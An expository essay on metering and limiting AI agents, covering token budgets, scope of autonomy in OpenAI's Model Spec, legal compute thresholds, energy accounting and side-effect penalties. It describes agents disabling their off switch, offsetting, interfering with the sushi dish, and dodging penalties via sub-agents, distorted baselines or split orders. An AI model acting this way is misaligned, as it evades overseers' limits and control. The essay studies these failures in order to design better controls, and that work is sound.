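Models respond to a stated budget, but not reliably. Ye and Tan summarise research on TALE, a method that gives a model a token budget for its reasoning. It reduced token use by 68% and accuracy by less than 5%. But when the budget was tight, models often exceeded it, which the TALE researchers called "token elasticity". A later method, BudgetThinker, inserts special markers while the model is writing and trains it to keep to the limit. SelfBudgeter has the model predict how many tokens a problem will need. These methods should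 bring token use closer to the budget, and newer models may keep to a budget more closely than the ones in these studies. But neither helps when a model has misjudged the task, which is when the retailer most needs the limit.

Telling the agent its budget is still worthwhile. Ye and Tan cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which allowing agents more tool calls did not by itself improve their performance, but making them aware of the budget helped them use a larger one. A warning also lets the agent leave its work in a consistent state. If the gateway halts the reconciliation without notice, half the supplier records may have new prices and half old ones.

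Ye and Tan base the warning on whichever resource is closest to running out:

utilisation = max(elapsed time / time limit, *c<sub>1</sub>* / *b<sub>1</sub>*, …, *c<sub>n</sub>* / *b<sub>n</sub>*).

Suppose the retailer's agents have used 900,000 of 2 million tokens, $34 of $40, and 50 of 120 minutes. The ratios are 45%, 85% and 42%, so utilisation, the highest of the three, is 85%. With a warning set at 80%, the agent would already have received an instruction to wrap up its searches.

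### OpenAI's scope of autonomy

The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) required OpenAI's agents and their users to share a clear "scope of autonomy", covering which sub-goals an agent may pursue, how much time or money it may spend, and when it has to ask. The suggested record had fields for a maximum cost, a latest time, the permitted tools and any constraints on them. Every scope also needed a shutdown timer, after which the agent had to stop until someone confirmed a new scope. In one example, an agent booking a business trip to London proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks the user to approve both before it books anything.

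The agent had to stay within the scope even when going outside it seemed to be in the user's interest. It could start sub-agents only if its instructions authorised this. Every sub-agent, including those started by other sub-agents, had to work under the same scope and obey any request to stop.

"The same scope" works well for a deadline or a list of permitted tools but is ambiguous for money. If the retailer's agent and its two sub-agents each hold a record with a maximum cost of $40, they could spend $120 in total without any of them exceeding its own limit. To limit the total to $40, they have to draw on one account or divide the amount under the delegation rule. Zhu and Wang find a similar gap in AIP, a system for passing permissions between agents. AIP attaches a dollar ceiling to each permission, but other software has to track what all the agents have spent together.

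OpenAI released a newer version on 29 October 2026, announcing it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found a new note that models should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which directly addresses leakage. But OpenAI also moved the section on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody outside the company can override, to the user level, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though it may change little, given what users could already permit.

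A root-level rule in OpenAI's Model Spec now requires models to treat side effects as real, even when a task looks like a test. This could help the retailer, because a trial on copied records is a better guide to live behaviour if the agent stays careful when it suspects a trial. However, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI still says its models in public use don't fully follow the document. The retailer should therefore set its $40 limit in the gateway as well as in the agent's instructions.

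### What the meter leaves out

OpenAI's October 2025 text listed side effects such as spending money, sending emails, deleting files, changing outside documents, sending sensitive data to a tool, expanding permissions and delegating to a sub-agent. It also listed generating tokens, since that uses the user's time and money. The retailer's meter measures the money and the tokens, and the delegation rule adds the sub-agents' use to the same account. The gateway could also count emails and deletions, but the count would not reflect how much each one matters.

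A ledger that records only payment amounts has the same weakness. KIberblick describes an example from the 2026 text in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the recipient's bank details have changed. In such a ledger, a $900 payment to a fraudster would look the same as one to the supplier.

Work done by an outside service can also go unmetered. Suppose the sub-agent that looks up suppliers pays $2 to another company's agent, which uses 500,000 tokens to find the answer. The retailer's ledger records the $2 but none of the tokens. Limiting both money and tokens therefore covers some of this work, but a free service would add nothing to either total. The retailer can restrict its agents to an approved list of tools, as Ye and Tan's contracts do, and limit the number of calls to each one, but it still won't know how much work the outside company did.

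Even a complete count of tokens omits the electricity and hardware used to produce them, as well as the training of the model, because none of these passes through the retailer's gateway.

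## Counting the energy, hardware and training behind the meter

Anyone setting an energy or carbon budget for the retailer's agent has to decide how much of the electricity, hardware and training used to produce its tokens to count, and that choice can change the total by a factor of several.

### From the chip to the cooling plant

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports unusually complete measurements of the electricity used to answer text prompts in Google's Gemini app. Google metered the machines that answer the prompts and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The median prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. The figure was 0.10 Wh when they counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres.

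Suppose the retailer's reconciliation takes 500 model calls, each using as much energy as that median prompt. The real total would probably be higher because an agent's calls often include long records, but the example shows how each layer adds to the total.

| What the account includes | Wh per prompt | Wh per run |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, in the most efficient data centres | 0.10 | 50 |
| AI chips, in all the data centres | 0.14 | 70 |
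| The above, plus ordinary processors and memory | 0.20 | 100 |
| The above, plus idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.22 | 110 |
| The above, plus cooling and power conversion | 0.24 | 120 |

The full figure is 2.4 times the narrow one, but only part of the difference comes from the wider boundary. Sampling all the data centres instead of the best ones raises the figure from 0.10 to 0.14, and adding the other equipment then multiplies it by 1.7.

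Elsworth and colleagues leave out the user's phone or laptop and the outside networks that carry the prompt, because Google doesn't operate them, and they leave training to future work. That boundary suits a company looking for ways to save its own energy. The retailer's run also uses the search service's computers and the suppliers' mail systems, so even 120 Wh would not cover all the electricity.

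The median is also the wrong figure for calculating a total. A few prompts use far more energy than the rest, and Elsworth and colleagues chose the median so that these wouldn't skew their estimate of typical use. But if nine calls use 0.2 Wh each and a tenth call uses 5 Wh, the total is 6.8 Wh, while ten times the median is only 2 Wh. A budget for agents needs the mean, or preferably a separate figure for long calls.

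Converting the energy into carbon also requires choosing whether to count clean electricity bought under contract. The grids that supplied Google's data centres in 2024 emitted an average of 345 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Google reports 94 grams after subtracting the clean electricity it had contracted. The 120 Wh therefore counts as 41 grams of emissions by the first method and 11 by the second. Making the machines adds about 5 grams, which is a tenth of the total by the first method and nearly a third by the second.

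### Making the chips

In *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) took apart an Nvidia A100, the card AI developers most often used for training from 2020 to 2023. They measured the components, ground them up and analysed the metals. They estimate that making one card emits 128 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that combines all greenhouse gases. Air freight and disposal bring the estimate to 141 kg.

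They then divide the card's burden among the hours it works:

burden per working hour = burden of the card / (lifespan in hours × share of that time in use).

With a three-year life and constant use, the result is 5.4 grams an hour. An earlier study assumed a six-year life and 85% use, which gives about 3 grams. The card's actual lifespan is unknown while it is still running, so two reasonable estimates can differ by almost a factor of two.

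Carbon is only one of the 16 kinds of harm that Falk and colleagues assess. In the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, electricity use caused 96.8% of the effect on the climate, but manufacturing caused 94.5% of the cancer-related toxicity. Most of that toxicity comes from the copper in the card's heatsink. Their figure for GPT-4's computing time comes from unofficial estimates, but these percentages don't depend on it, because the effects of electricity use and manufacturing both grow in proportion to the number of hours. Manufacturing the card would therefore be a small part of an agent's carbon budget but most of its budget for cancer-related toxicity.

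### Training and failed experiments

The clearest case for training is BLOOM, an open language model trained in France in 2022. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a 2026 Amazon paper by Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, adds up its emissions layer by layer. The electricity the chips used while working caused 24.7 tonnes. Idle machines and shared equipment bring the total to 39.3 tonnes, and making the hardware brings it to 50.5. Including experiments, failed runs and tests as well as the final run raises it to 123.8 tonnes, five times the first figure.

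The final run therefore accounts for 41% of the project. (Bashir and colleagues give 37%, which doesn't match their own totals.) The final run was about 50% of the project for OLMo, another open language model, but 4% for Moshi, a speech model that a new laboratory built from scratch. A new design needs more experiments, so an accountant can't estimate the missing part by multiplying the final run by a standard factor.

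Bashir and colleagues sort these choices into four boundary dimensions:

- Activity is the set of development stages that count, from the final run alone to the whole project.
- Power is the electricity that counts within those stages, from the working chips alone to the whole data centre.
- Life cycle determines whether the account includes making the hardware.
- Geography determines how much carbon the account assigns to each unit of electricity.

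Location can matter as much as the other factors. The grid that powered the training of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, emitted 7.5 times as much carbon per kilowatt-hour as BLOOM's. Estimates can also differ for the same grid. Falk and colleagues put the emissions from BLOOM's chips at 38.9 tonnes instead of 24.7, mainly because their figure for French electricity includes imports and transmission losses.

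A company could settle some of these choices today by publishing what it already knows, such as the electricity used in the final run. Others require records that few companies keep, such as the energy used in each failed experiment. For physical products, industries agree on category rules that specify which stages every assessment must include. AI training has no such rules, and Bashir and colleagues think it is too early for a full set.

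Researchers don't agree on what "life cycle" means. *From Cradle to Cloud* found that some studies use it for only training and inference (running a finished model), while others include data collection or hardware. Of the 61 works it reviewed, 36 covered inference and 31 covered training, but only 8 covered experiments and 5 covered data preparation. None treated fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, as a separate stage.

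These differences are built into footprint calculators. *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* (Mozafari, 2026) compares three of them on the same example, a 24-day training run on 512 A100 cards. CodeCarbon, which leaves out cooling and manufacturing, gave 19.8 tonnes. Green Algorithms, which includes cooling, gave 22.5 tonnes. Mozafari's own calculator, which includes both cooling and manufacturing, gave 26.8 tonnes, including 1 tonne from manufacturing.

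The assumed power draw of the cards matters more than all of that. Mozafari assumed 39% of rated power, whereas Falk and colleagues assumed 100% for training. At full power, Mozafari's electricity figure would be two and a half times as high. A stated boundary can also be wrong. In a smaller example, Mozafari lists hardware as included in a total of 665 kg, but electricity and cooling alone add up to exactly 665 kg.

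### Training compute in law

Lawmakers have to draw a similar boundary when they decide which AI models need closer oversight. Several use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it tends to rise with the model's abilities and a developer can estimate it early. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has high-impact capabilities and so poses a systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties. Since 2 August 2026, a provider that breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

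The European Commission (2025) explains what to count in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For many large language models, a developer can estimate the main part as

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion such values and 8 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the threshold.

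Suppose the developer also used 10<sup>24</sup> operations to generate synthetic training data (text written by another model) and kept only the best tenth of it. The European Commission also counts the computation used to generate the discarded samples, so the total is 1.06 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the model is above the threshold. But the guidelines exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, so the developer could publish the data and argue that the model is back under the threshold, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

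The guidelines also exclude failed data-generation experiments and experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something. This is defensible because the law's aim is to measure capability. BLOOM's failed runs belong in its carbon account because they used electricity, whether or not they improved the model. But under the guidelines a discarded sample counts and a failed experiment doesn't, which leaves the developer room to choose the more convenient description.

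California sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act sets the same threshold, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as bringing the law closer to California's. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) say the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet in force.

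| | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, in operations | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Fine-tuning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Synthetic data | Counted unless public | Not listed | Not listed |
| Training of a model used as a teacher | Excluded | Not listed | Clause on distilled models removed |

The last row concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, and the smaller model took 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, including those used to generate the teacher's outputs. The EU count for the smaller model is a fifth of the threshold, even if it can do most of what the teacher can. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that New York's original law would have covered distilled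 models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the 2026 amendment removed that clause.

The EU has a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. On that test alone, several companies could each add 30% in turn without any of them taking on those duties, much as the retailer's agent could send ten orders of 40 crates to keep each one under a limit of 50.

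### Seven principles, judged

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles meant to make such counts harder to game. The most important is to count everything a project uses to produce the finished system, including the training of teacher models. The paper cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of a stronger model that helped train it. Counting teachers works well for a threshold because nobody needs to add different models' totals together, so ten models can each include the full cost of the same teacher. Casper and colleagues admit that general research is harder to assign. They credited the Commission's earlier draft with counting teachers, but the final guidelines exclude the training of teacher models.

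Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that anyone can obtain for free, partly because records of how people made them are often poor. A developer could exploit this by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it as an open resource. They suggest counting anything the developer itself released in the previous six months or so, but a developer could get around this by waiting longer. The exemption makes the count practical but a worse guide to capability, because a free model contributes as much capability as one built in-house.

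Work done only to reduce risks to society would also be exempt, so that the count doesn't discourage safety testing. The European Commission already exempts evaluations. An exemption makes sense for a capability threshold, but an energy account has to include the tests because they use electricity. Exempting checks from an agent's token budget would also be a bad rule, because the retailer's agent could describe half its work as checking. Reserving a fixed number of tokens for the sub-agent that checks the orders would protect that work while still counting it.

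Developers often have to estimate because they can't know how much compute an outside service used. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%. A developer who reports 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations may therefore have used as many as 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so two people estimating in good faith could put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold. Treating any estimate within 30% of the threshold as over it would catch most of these cases, but would also include some models that fall below it.

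Itemised reports are probably the most useful of the seven proposals. BLOOM appears in so many studies because its developers published the layers separately, so readers can subtract any they reject. Casper and colleagues want each item to come with its calculation and the reasons for any exemption. Providing these details takes work and may expose trade secrets, but without them a regulator can't distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate misreporting.

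They also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the rules. Data written by people is expensive but takes almost no compute, while data written by machines is cheap but takes a lot, so a developer limited on only one can shift its work to the other. The separate limits in an agent's resource budget prevent the same substitution. As Cooley describes New York's original law, a model trained in the ordinary way had to exceed both $100 million and 10<sup>26</sup> operations to be covered. Requiring both makes a rule easier to escape. An amendment closed that gap by removing the dollar test, but it opened another for distillation.

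Finally, Casper and colleagues call for regular updates to the thresholds and the counting rules, perhaps every three or six months. California requires a yearly review of its definitions, ZwillGen notes. According to the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), models behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks. The threshold will therefore need to change. But a developer planning a long training run needs to know what will count when the run ends. A yearly revision that applies only to runs started afterwards seems more workable than a quarterly one.

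### What the agent can change

The retailer's budget has to influence what the agent does next, whereas a legal threshold classifies a model and a carbon report describes burdens that have mostly already occurred. An upstream item therefore belongs in the budget only if the agent's choices can change it. Bashir and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the software that decides where to run a job. Its decisions can't undo the emissions from making the chips, and including them in the calculation can lead to a worse choice.

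Suppose the agent can do the reconciliation with model A, which uses 120 Wh of electricity, or model B, which uses 100 Wh. Both models already exist, so choosing A uses 20 Wh more electricity and recovers none of the energy used to train B. But A looks better if an accountant adds a share of the training energy, which is 10 Wh for A because it has many users and 50 Wh for B because it has few. The totals are then 130 Wh for A and 150 Wh for B.

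This argument would excuse everyone if it were applied to every decision. Millions of runs together make Google buy more chips, even though no single run does. Each item should go in the budget of whoever can change it. The retailer can consider hardware and training when it chooses a supplier for the year, and the developer can consider them when it decides whether to train another model.

| Upstream item | Can the agent change it during a run? | Whose budget? |
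|---|---|---|
| Electricity for chips, processors and memory | Yes, with fewer or shorter calls or a smaller model | The agent's |
| Cooling | Yes, in proportion to that electricity | The agent's, as a fixed percentage |
| Carbon content of the electricity | Only if it can choose when or where to run | The agent's, if it has that choice |
| Idle machines and networks | Hardly at all | The companies that run them |
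| Making the chips | No, unless it can order hardware | The cloud company's, and the retailer's when choosing a supplier |
| Training and experiments behind an existing model | No | The developer's, and the retailer's when choosing a supplier |
| Training that the agent itself starts | Yes | The agent's, including failed attempts |

Mozafari describes a university cluster that cut its monthly emissions from 665 kg to 450 kg by running jobs when the grid was cleaner, without changing its energy use. That calculation uses the average carbon content of the electricity at each hour. If the same gas plant would supply the extra power at either time, moving the job would not reduce emissions. A budget meant to guide when to run jobs therefore needs the consequential figure, which is the change in emissions that moving a job would cause.

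Training by the agent is easy to miss because most agents only use existing models. But an agent with access to a cloud account could use a large model to write examples, train a small model on them, and then do its remaining work with the small model, using very little energy. A meter that covered only the remaining work would show a saving. The retailer has to count generating the examples and training the small model as part of the agent's use, but not the large model's original training, which had already happened. The EU draws the same line for distillation. This is the right boundary for limiting an agent's energy use, though it is a poor basis for judging how capable the small model is.

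In practice the retailer can't meter a cloud company's electricity during a run. Elsworth and colleagues averaged their measurements over a day or longer. The gateway could instead multiply each model's tokens by a published energy figure before allowing a call, which would make the limit timely and repeatable, though only as accurate as the figure. The figure would also need to be recent, since the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. An energy limit calculated this way is equivalent to a token limit if the agent can use only one model, in one place and at one time.

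## Measuring impact: the comparison world and the size of the change

Staff, suppliers and other software keep changing the retailer's world whether or not the agent does anything, so the agent's impact can't be metered from zero the way its energy use can. The limit of 20 unwanted crates therefore needs an impact measure, a formula that turns the difference between an agent's effects and a baseline into a number. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) divides the design of such a formula into choosing a baseline and choosing how to score the distance from it.

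They worked with agents that learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. At each step, such an agent receives

reward for the task − *β* × *d*(actual state, baseline state),

where *d* is the deviation from the baseline and *β* sets how heavily it counts. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase at little cost, so a moderate penalty is enough to save the vase. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. A fixed limit can't make that trade, so the retailer has to subtract the crates its task requires before counting the rest.

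### Three comparison worlds

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. Once the customer has eaten, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent that loses reward for every departure from that state may take the dish off the belt. This is called interference. In the retailer's case, if staff updated 50 prices while the agent was working, this baseline would count all 50 changes against the agent. The agent could then improve its score by changing them back.

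The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes a problem in a second gridworld, where a vase on a moving belt will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by rescuing the vase from the belt. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Undoing an effect to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

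*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, so the agent is penalized once for lifting the vase and not again for leaving it alone afterwards.

However, comparing one step at a time can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later. When it hits the ground, the breakage doesn't count, because the vase would also have broken if the agent had done nothing at that step. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates both worlds into the future with the agent idle. This requires a model of how the world works, which the retailer has for its own systems because it can test an edit on copied records.

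Even with rollouts, an agent can have no incentive to prevent harm it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. But once the door is open, the broken vase is part of what happens by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

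### Delayed effects and offsetting

The retailer's stock program shows why both problems are hard to fix together. In the first case below, the agent corrects an old error in the records that would have made the program order 400 crates tonight instead of 40. In the second, the agent introduces the same error into correct records, then corrects it before the program runs. The table counts every difference in crates, up or down, and the stepwise figures include rollouts.

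| What the agent does | Inaction since the start | Stepwise inaction | The correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects an old error | 360, or 0 if it puts the error back | 360, and 360 more if it puts the error back | 0 |
| Makes an error and corrects it | 0 | 720 | 0 |

With the inaction baseline, the agent can lower its penalty by cleaning up its mistakes, but also by undoing its useful corrections. Switching to the stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo those corrections, but the agent is then penalized as much for cleaning up a mistake as for making it.

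In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommended comparing the outcome with a world where the agent had done nothing since the start, because they wanted to catch delayed effects reliably. A designer can then discourage harmful offsetting through the task itself, by rewarding the agent only while the vase remains off the belt. Naiff and Goel suggest limiting the comparison to a window of time as a compromise. An agent should usually reverse a temporary change it made a few minutes ago, such as opening a door. Reversing a change from last year could do more harm, because other people have made plans around it. For the retailer, one two-hour run is a sensible window. The agent could undo edits it made during the run, but would need permission to reverse anything from an earlier one.

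Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if the driver did nothing at any point. Spilling coffee over the seats is no worse than a crash, so the driver isn't penalized for it.

The last column of the table avoids these problems by comparing the result with the order the shop needs, but the retailer then has to know what that order is. It could use average sales over the past eight weeks, a figure two accountants could calculate before the agent acts and get the same answer. That figure would be wrong in the run-up to Christmas. Also, an agent that overlooked an old error would score 360 without having changed anything. That score is reasonable if the agent's job is to find errors, but it then measures the quality of the agent's work as well as its impact.

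### Carbon offsets

Companies that buy carbon offsets face a similar difficulty with baselines. They pay someone else to reduce emissions, then subtract the reduction from their own total. A reduction is additional only if it would not have happened without the payment. If a company pays a forest owner not to cut down trees holding 1,000 tonnes of carbon, but the owner would otherwise have cut down trees holding only 100 tonnes, the payment saved 100 tonnes, because the other 900 would have stayed in the trees without it.

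The same test can apply to an agent that claims credit for preventing harm. If it cancels a mistaken order that the supplier was about to reject, it has prevented very little. But additionality doesn't remove the incentive for offsetting. The agent that rescued the vase did prevent it from breaking, and the inaction baseline penalised it for that.

Most of an agent's effects don't cancel each other out. A carbon buyer can argue that a tonne saved elsewhere makes up for a tonne emitted here, because both mix into the same atmosphere. But if an agent orders 30 unwanted crates of soap and then cancels 30 crates of milk, the shop has too much soap and no milk, even though the net change is zero crates. ISO 14067, the standard for the carbon footprints of products, excludes offsets from the footprint, and the retailer should similarly add up unwanted changes without subtracting beneficial ones.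 The exception is an exact reversal, such as withdrawing the soap order before the supplier has started packing it.

The seller of an offset also benefits from a pessimistic baseline, since a forest owner earns more by claiming that every tree would otherwise have been cut down soon. An agent that calculates its own baseline has a similar incentive to distort it. Naiff and Goel warn that the agent could develop a distorted model of the world in which its actions appear to have little impact. The retailer should therefore run the comparison itself, on copies the agent can't edit.

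### Measuring the distance

Once the retailer has a baseline, it must decide how much each difference from it matters. Counting crates works for orders but not for deleted files or closed accounts. Researchers looked for a general measure by asking what an action makes possible or impossible afterwards.

One early measure, unreachability, depends on how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Its weakness is that every irreversible change receives the maximum score, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) measure how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it is already there. For a current state *c*, a baseline state *b* and a world with *n* possible states, the deviation is

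*d* = (1/*n*) × Σ<sub>*s*</sub> max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*c*; *s*), 0).

Relative reachability is the average loss of access to all the states, ignoring any gains. In a third gridworld, a box blocks the agent's path. The agent can push it into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways. It can't restore the exact starting state after either move, so unreachability scores both at 1. Suppose the world had 100 states, all equally easy to reach from the baseline, and the corner move ruled out 60 of them while the sideways move ruled out 10. Relative reachability would then score the corner move at 0.6 and the sideways move at 0.1, so the agent would have a reason to take the longer route.

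Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency*, looks at goals instead of states. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, which are not part of the task, and the agent learns how well it could pursue each one. Let *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) be the value it could achieve on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. Then

penalty = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅)|,

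scale = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅),

and the agent receives its ordinary reward minus *λ* × penalty / scale, where *λ* is a weight that the designer sets.

Suppose the retailer's agent is considering a one-year exclusive contract with a wholesaler.

| Auxiliary goal | Value if it does nothing | Value after signing | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shop stocked | 10 | 10 | 0 |
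| Switch to a cheaper supplier | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Fill a rush order | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 6 |

The penalty is 6 and the scale is 20, so the ratio is 0.3. Both totals are 20, so comparing them would miss the changes in individual goals, which is why AUP compares the goals one by one. If only losses counted, the penalty would be 3 and the ratio 0.15.

Turner and colleagues would penalise the agent for becoming better at filling rush orders, because they count gains in ability as well as losses. If a measure ignored gains, an agent could disable its own off switch without penalty. It would keep its ability to pursue nearly every goal, which is only a gain compared with a world where someone turns it off. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can discourage improvements people would welcome. The retailer wants its agent to improve the records but not to acquire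 new powers, so it would make sense to count gains in the agent's own access and permissions but only losses elsewhere.

### What the gridworlds showed

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations of baseline and measure on learning agents, averaging the results over 20 repetitions. In the table, "reachability" means relative reachability and "utility" means attainable utility.

| World and bad behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
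|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: taking the dish | Reachability and utility fail | All pass | All pass |
| Vase: putting it back on the belt | All pass | Most versions fail | All pass |
| Box: pushing it into the corner | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails |

On a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour and 0 is the bad behaviour, the agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. A badly chosen penalty lowered both scores to 0. The box world, where the agent scored 0 without a penalty, was the only one of these worlds where a penalty prevented damage.

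*Conservative Agency* reports a similar experiment with five gridworlds, including one with an off switch. AUP passed all five when it had a perfect model of the world and looked nine steps ahead. Changing one part of the design was enough to make it fail:

- With the starting state as the baseline, it interfered with a moving pallet and disabled the off switch.
- With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back on the belt.
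- Counting only losses, it disabled the off switch.
- Looking only one step ahead, it also disabled the off switch.

The last failure came from a delayed effect. The agent had two steps to disable the switch, so it could still do so after one idle step, and it seemed to lose almost nothing by waiting. In an example where staying switched on is the only auxiliary goal, the paper's default settings give a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250.

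The two papers report different results for the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents given any penalty with that baseline left the off switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The weight on the penalty probably explains the difference. Krakovna and colleagues chose the best-performing weight for each world, whereas Turner and colleagues kept it at 0.67 and found that their agent left the switch alone only when the weight was above 1. Two accountants using the same baseline and a similar measure could therefore judge the same design differently.

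The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues derived a related measure from the tasks that someone might want done later. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The method rewards the agent for keeping tasks possible that would also have been possible if it had done nothing. In predictable worlds this gives the same incentives as relative reachability. An exact calculation prevented both side effects and interference in the four worlds where it could run, but it ran out of memory in the largest world, which had three boxes and three coins. There, a neural network that estimated the values instead left an average of 1.04 side effects per attempt. This is fewer than the 3 left by an agent without the method, but still too many for a limit that has to hold.

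### Choosing goals and weights

Auxiliary goals play much the same role as the categories of harm in a life-cycle assessment. Even the conversion factors within a single category involve a choice. A tonne of methane counts as about 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide if the assessor measures warming over 20 years, but about 30 tonnes over 100 years. To combine climate change with water pollution in a single score, the assessor also has to weight the categories against each other. ISO 14044 states that such weights are based on value choices rather than science, and prohibits weighting in studies that support public claims that one product is better than another.

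The wholesaler contract's ratio was 0.3 with equal weights, but different weights can change it considerably. If the purchasing manager considers the freedom to switch suppliers five times as important as each of the other two goals, the penalty becomes 18 and the scale 36, so the ratio rises to 0.5. If the warehouse manager doesn't care about switching and removes that goal, the ratio falls to 3/16, or about 0.19. Whoever chooses the list can also make almost any action look minor by adding goals that the action doesn't affect. Adding ten such goals, each worth 10, would lower the contract's original ratio from 0.3 to 0.05.

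Krakovna and colleagues' basic formula gives every state equal weight, but that isn't neutral either. If a crate in a warehouse can stand in any of 1,000 places and a customer's account is either intact or deleted, there are 2,000 possible states. Jamming the crate permanently in one place rules out 1,998 of them, while permanently deleting the account rules out only 1,000, so the stuck crate scores about twice as high. Most people would consider the deletion worse, and the scores also depend on how precisely the crate's position is described. The paper suggests giving some states more weight and learning the weights from people's feedback.

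Turner and colleagues offer some evidence that the exact goals matter less than this suggests. They generated their auxiliary goals at random, and in the box world as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour. They attribute this to overlap between goals, since a box stuck in a corner obstructs many different plans. But the worlds were tiny, and every object in them was within the agent's reach. AUP also measures changes in what the agent itself can achieve, so it may miss a supplier's loss of a week's income if the agent's own options stay the same. An agent could also avoid the penalty for gaining power by giving the power to a sub-agent.

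Naiff and Goel think people may agree about impact more readily than about value. Two managers could disagree about whether an exclusive contract is a good idea and still agree that it is a big step. When people disagree about impact too, Naiff and Goel suggest using the highest estimate. Given estimates of 0.19 and 0.5, the retailer would use 0.5. This works well for an agent because overestimating usually leads only to a request for approval. It is harder to use in an LCA of two products, because exaggerating one product's harm makes the other look better.

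The retailer can follow LCA practice and publish the list of categories, the factors and the unweighted results. It should settle the list before the run so that neither the agent nor a manager can weaken it later. Two accountants will then get the same number even if they would have preferred different weights.

### SafeLife

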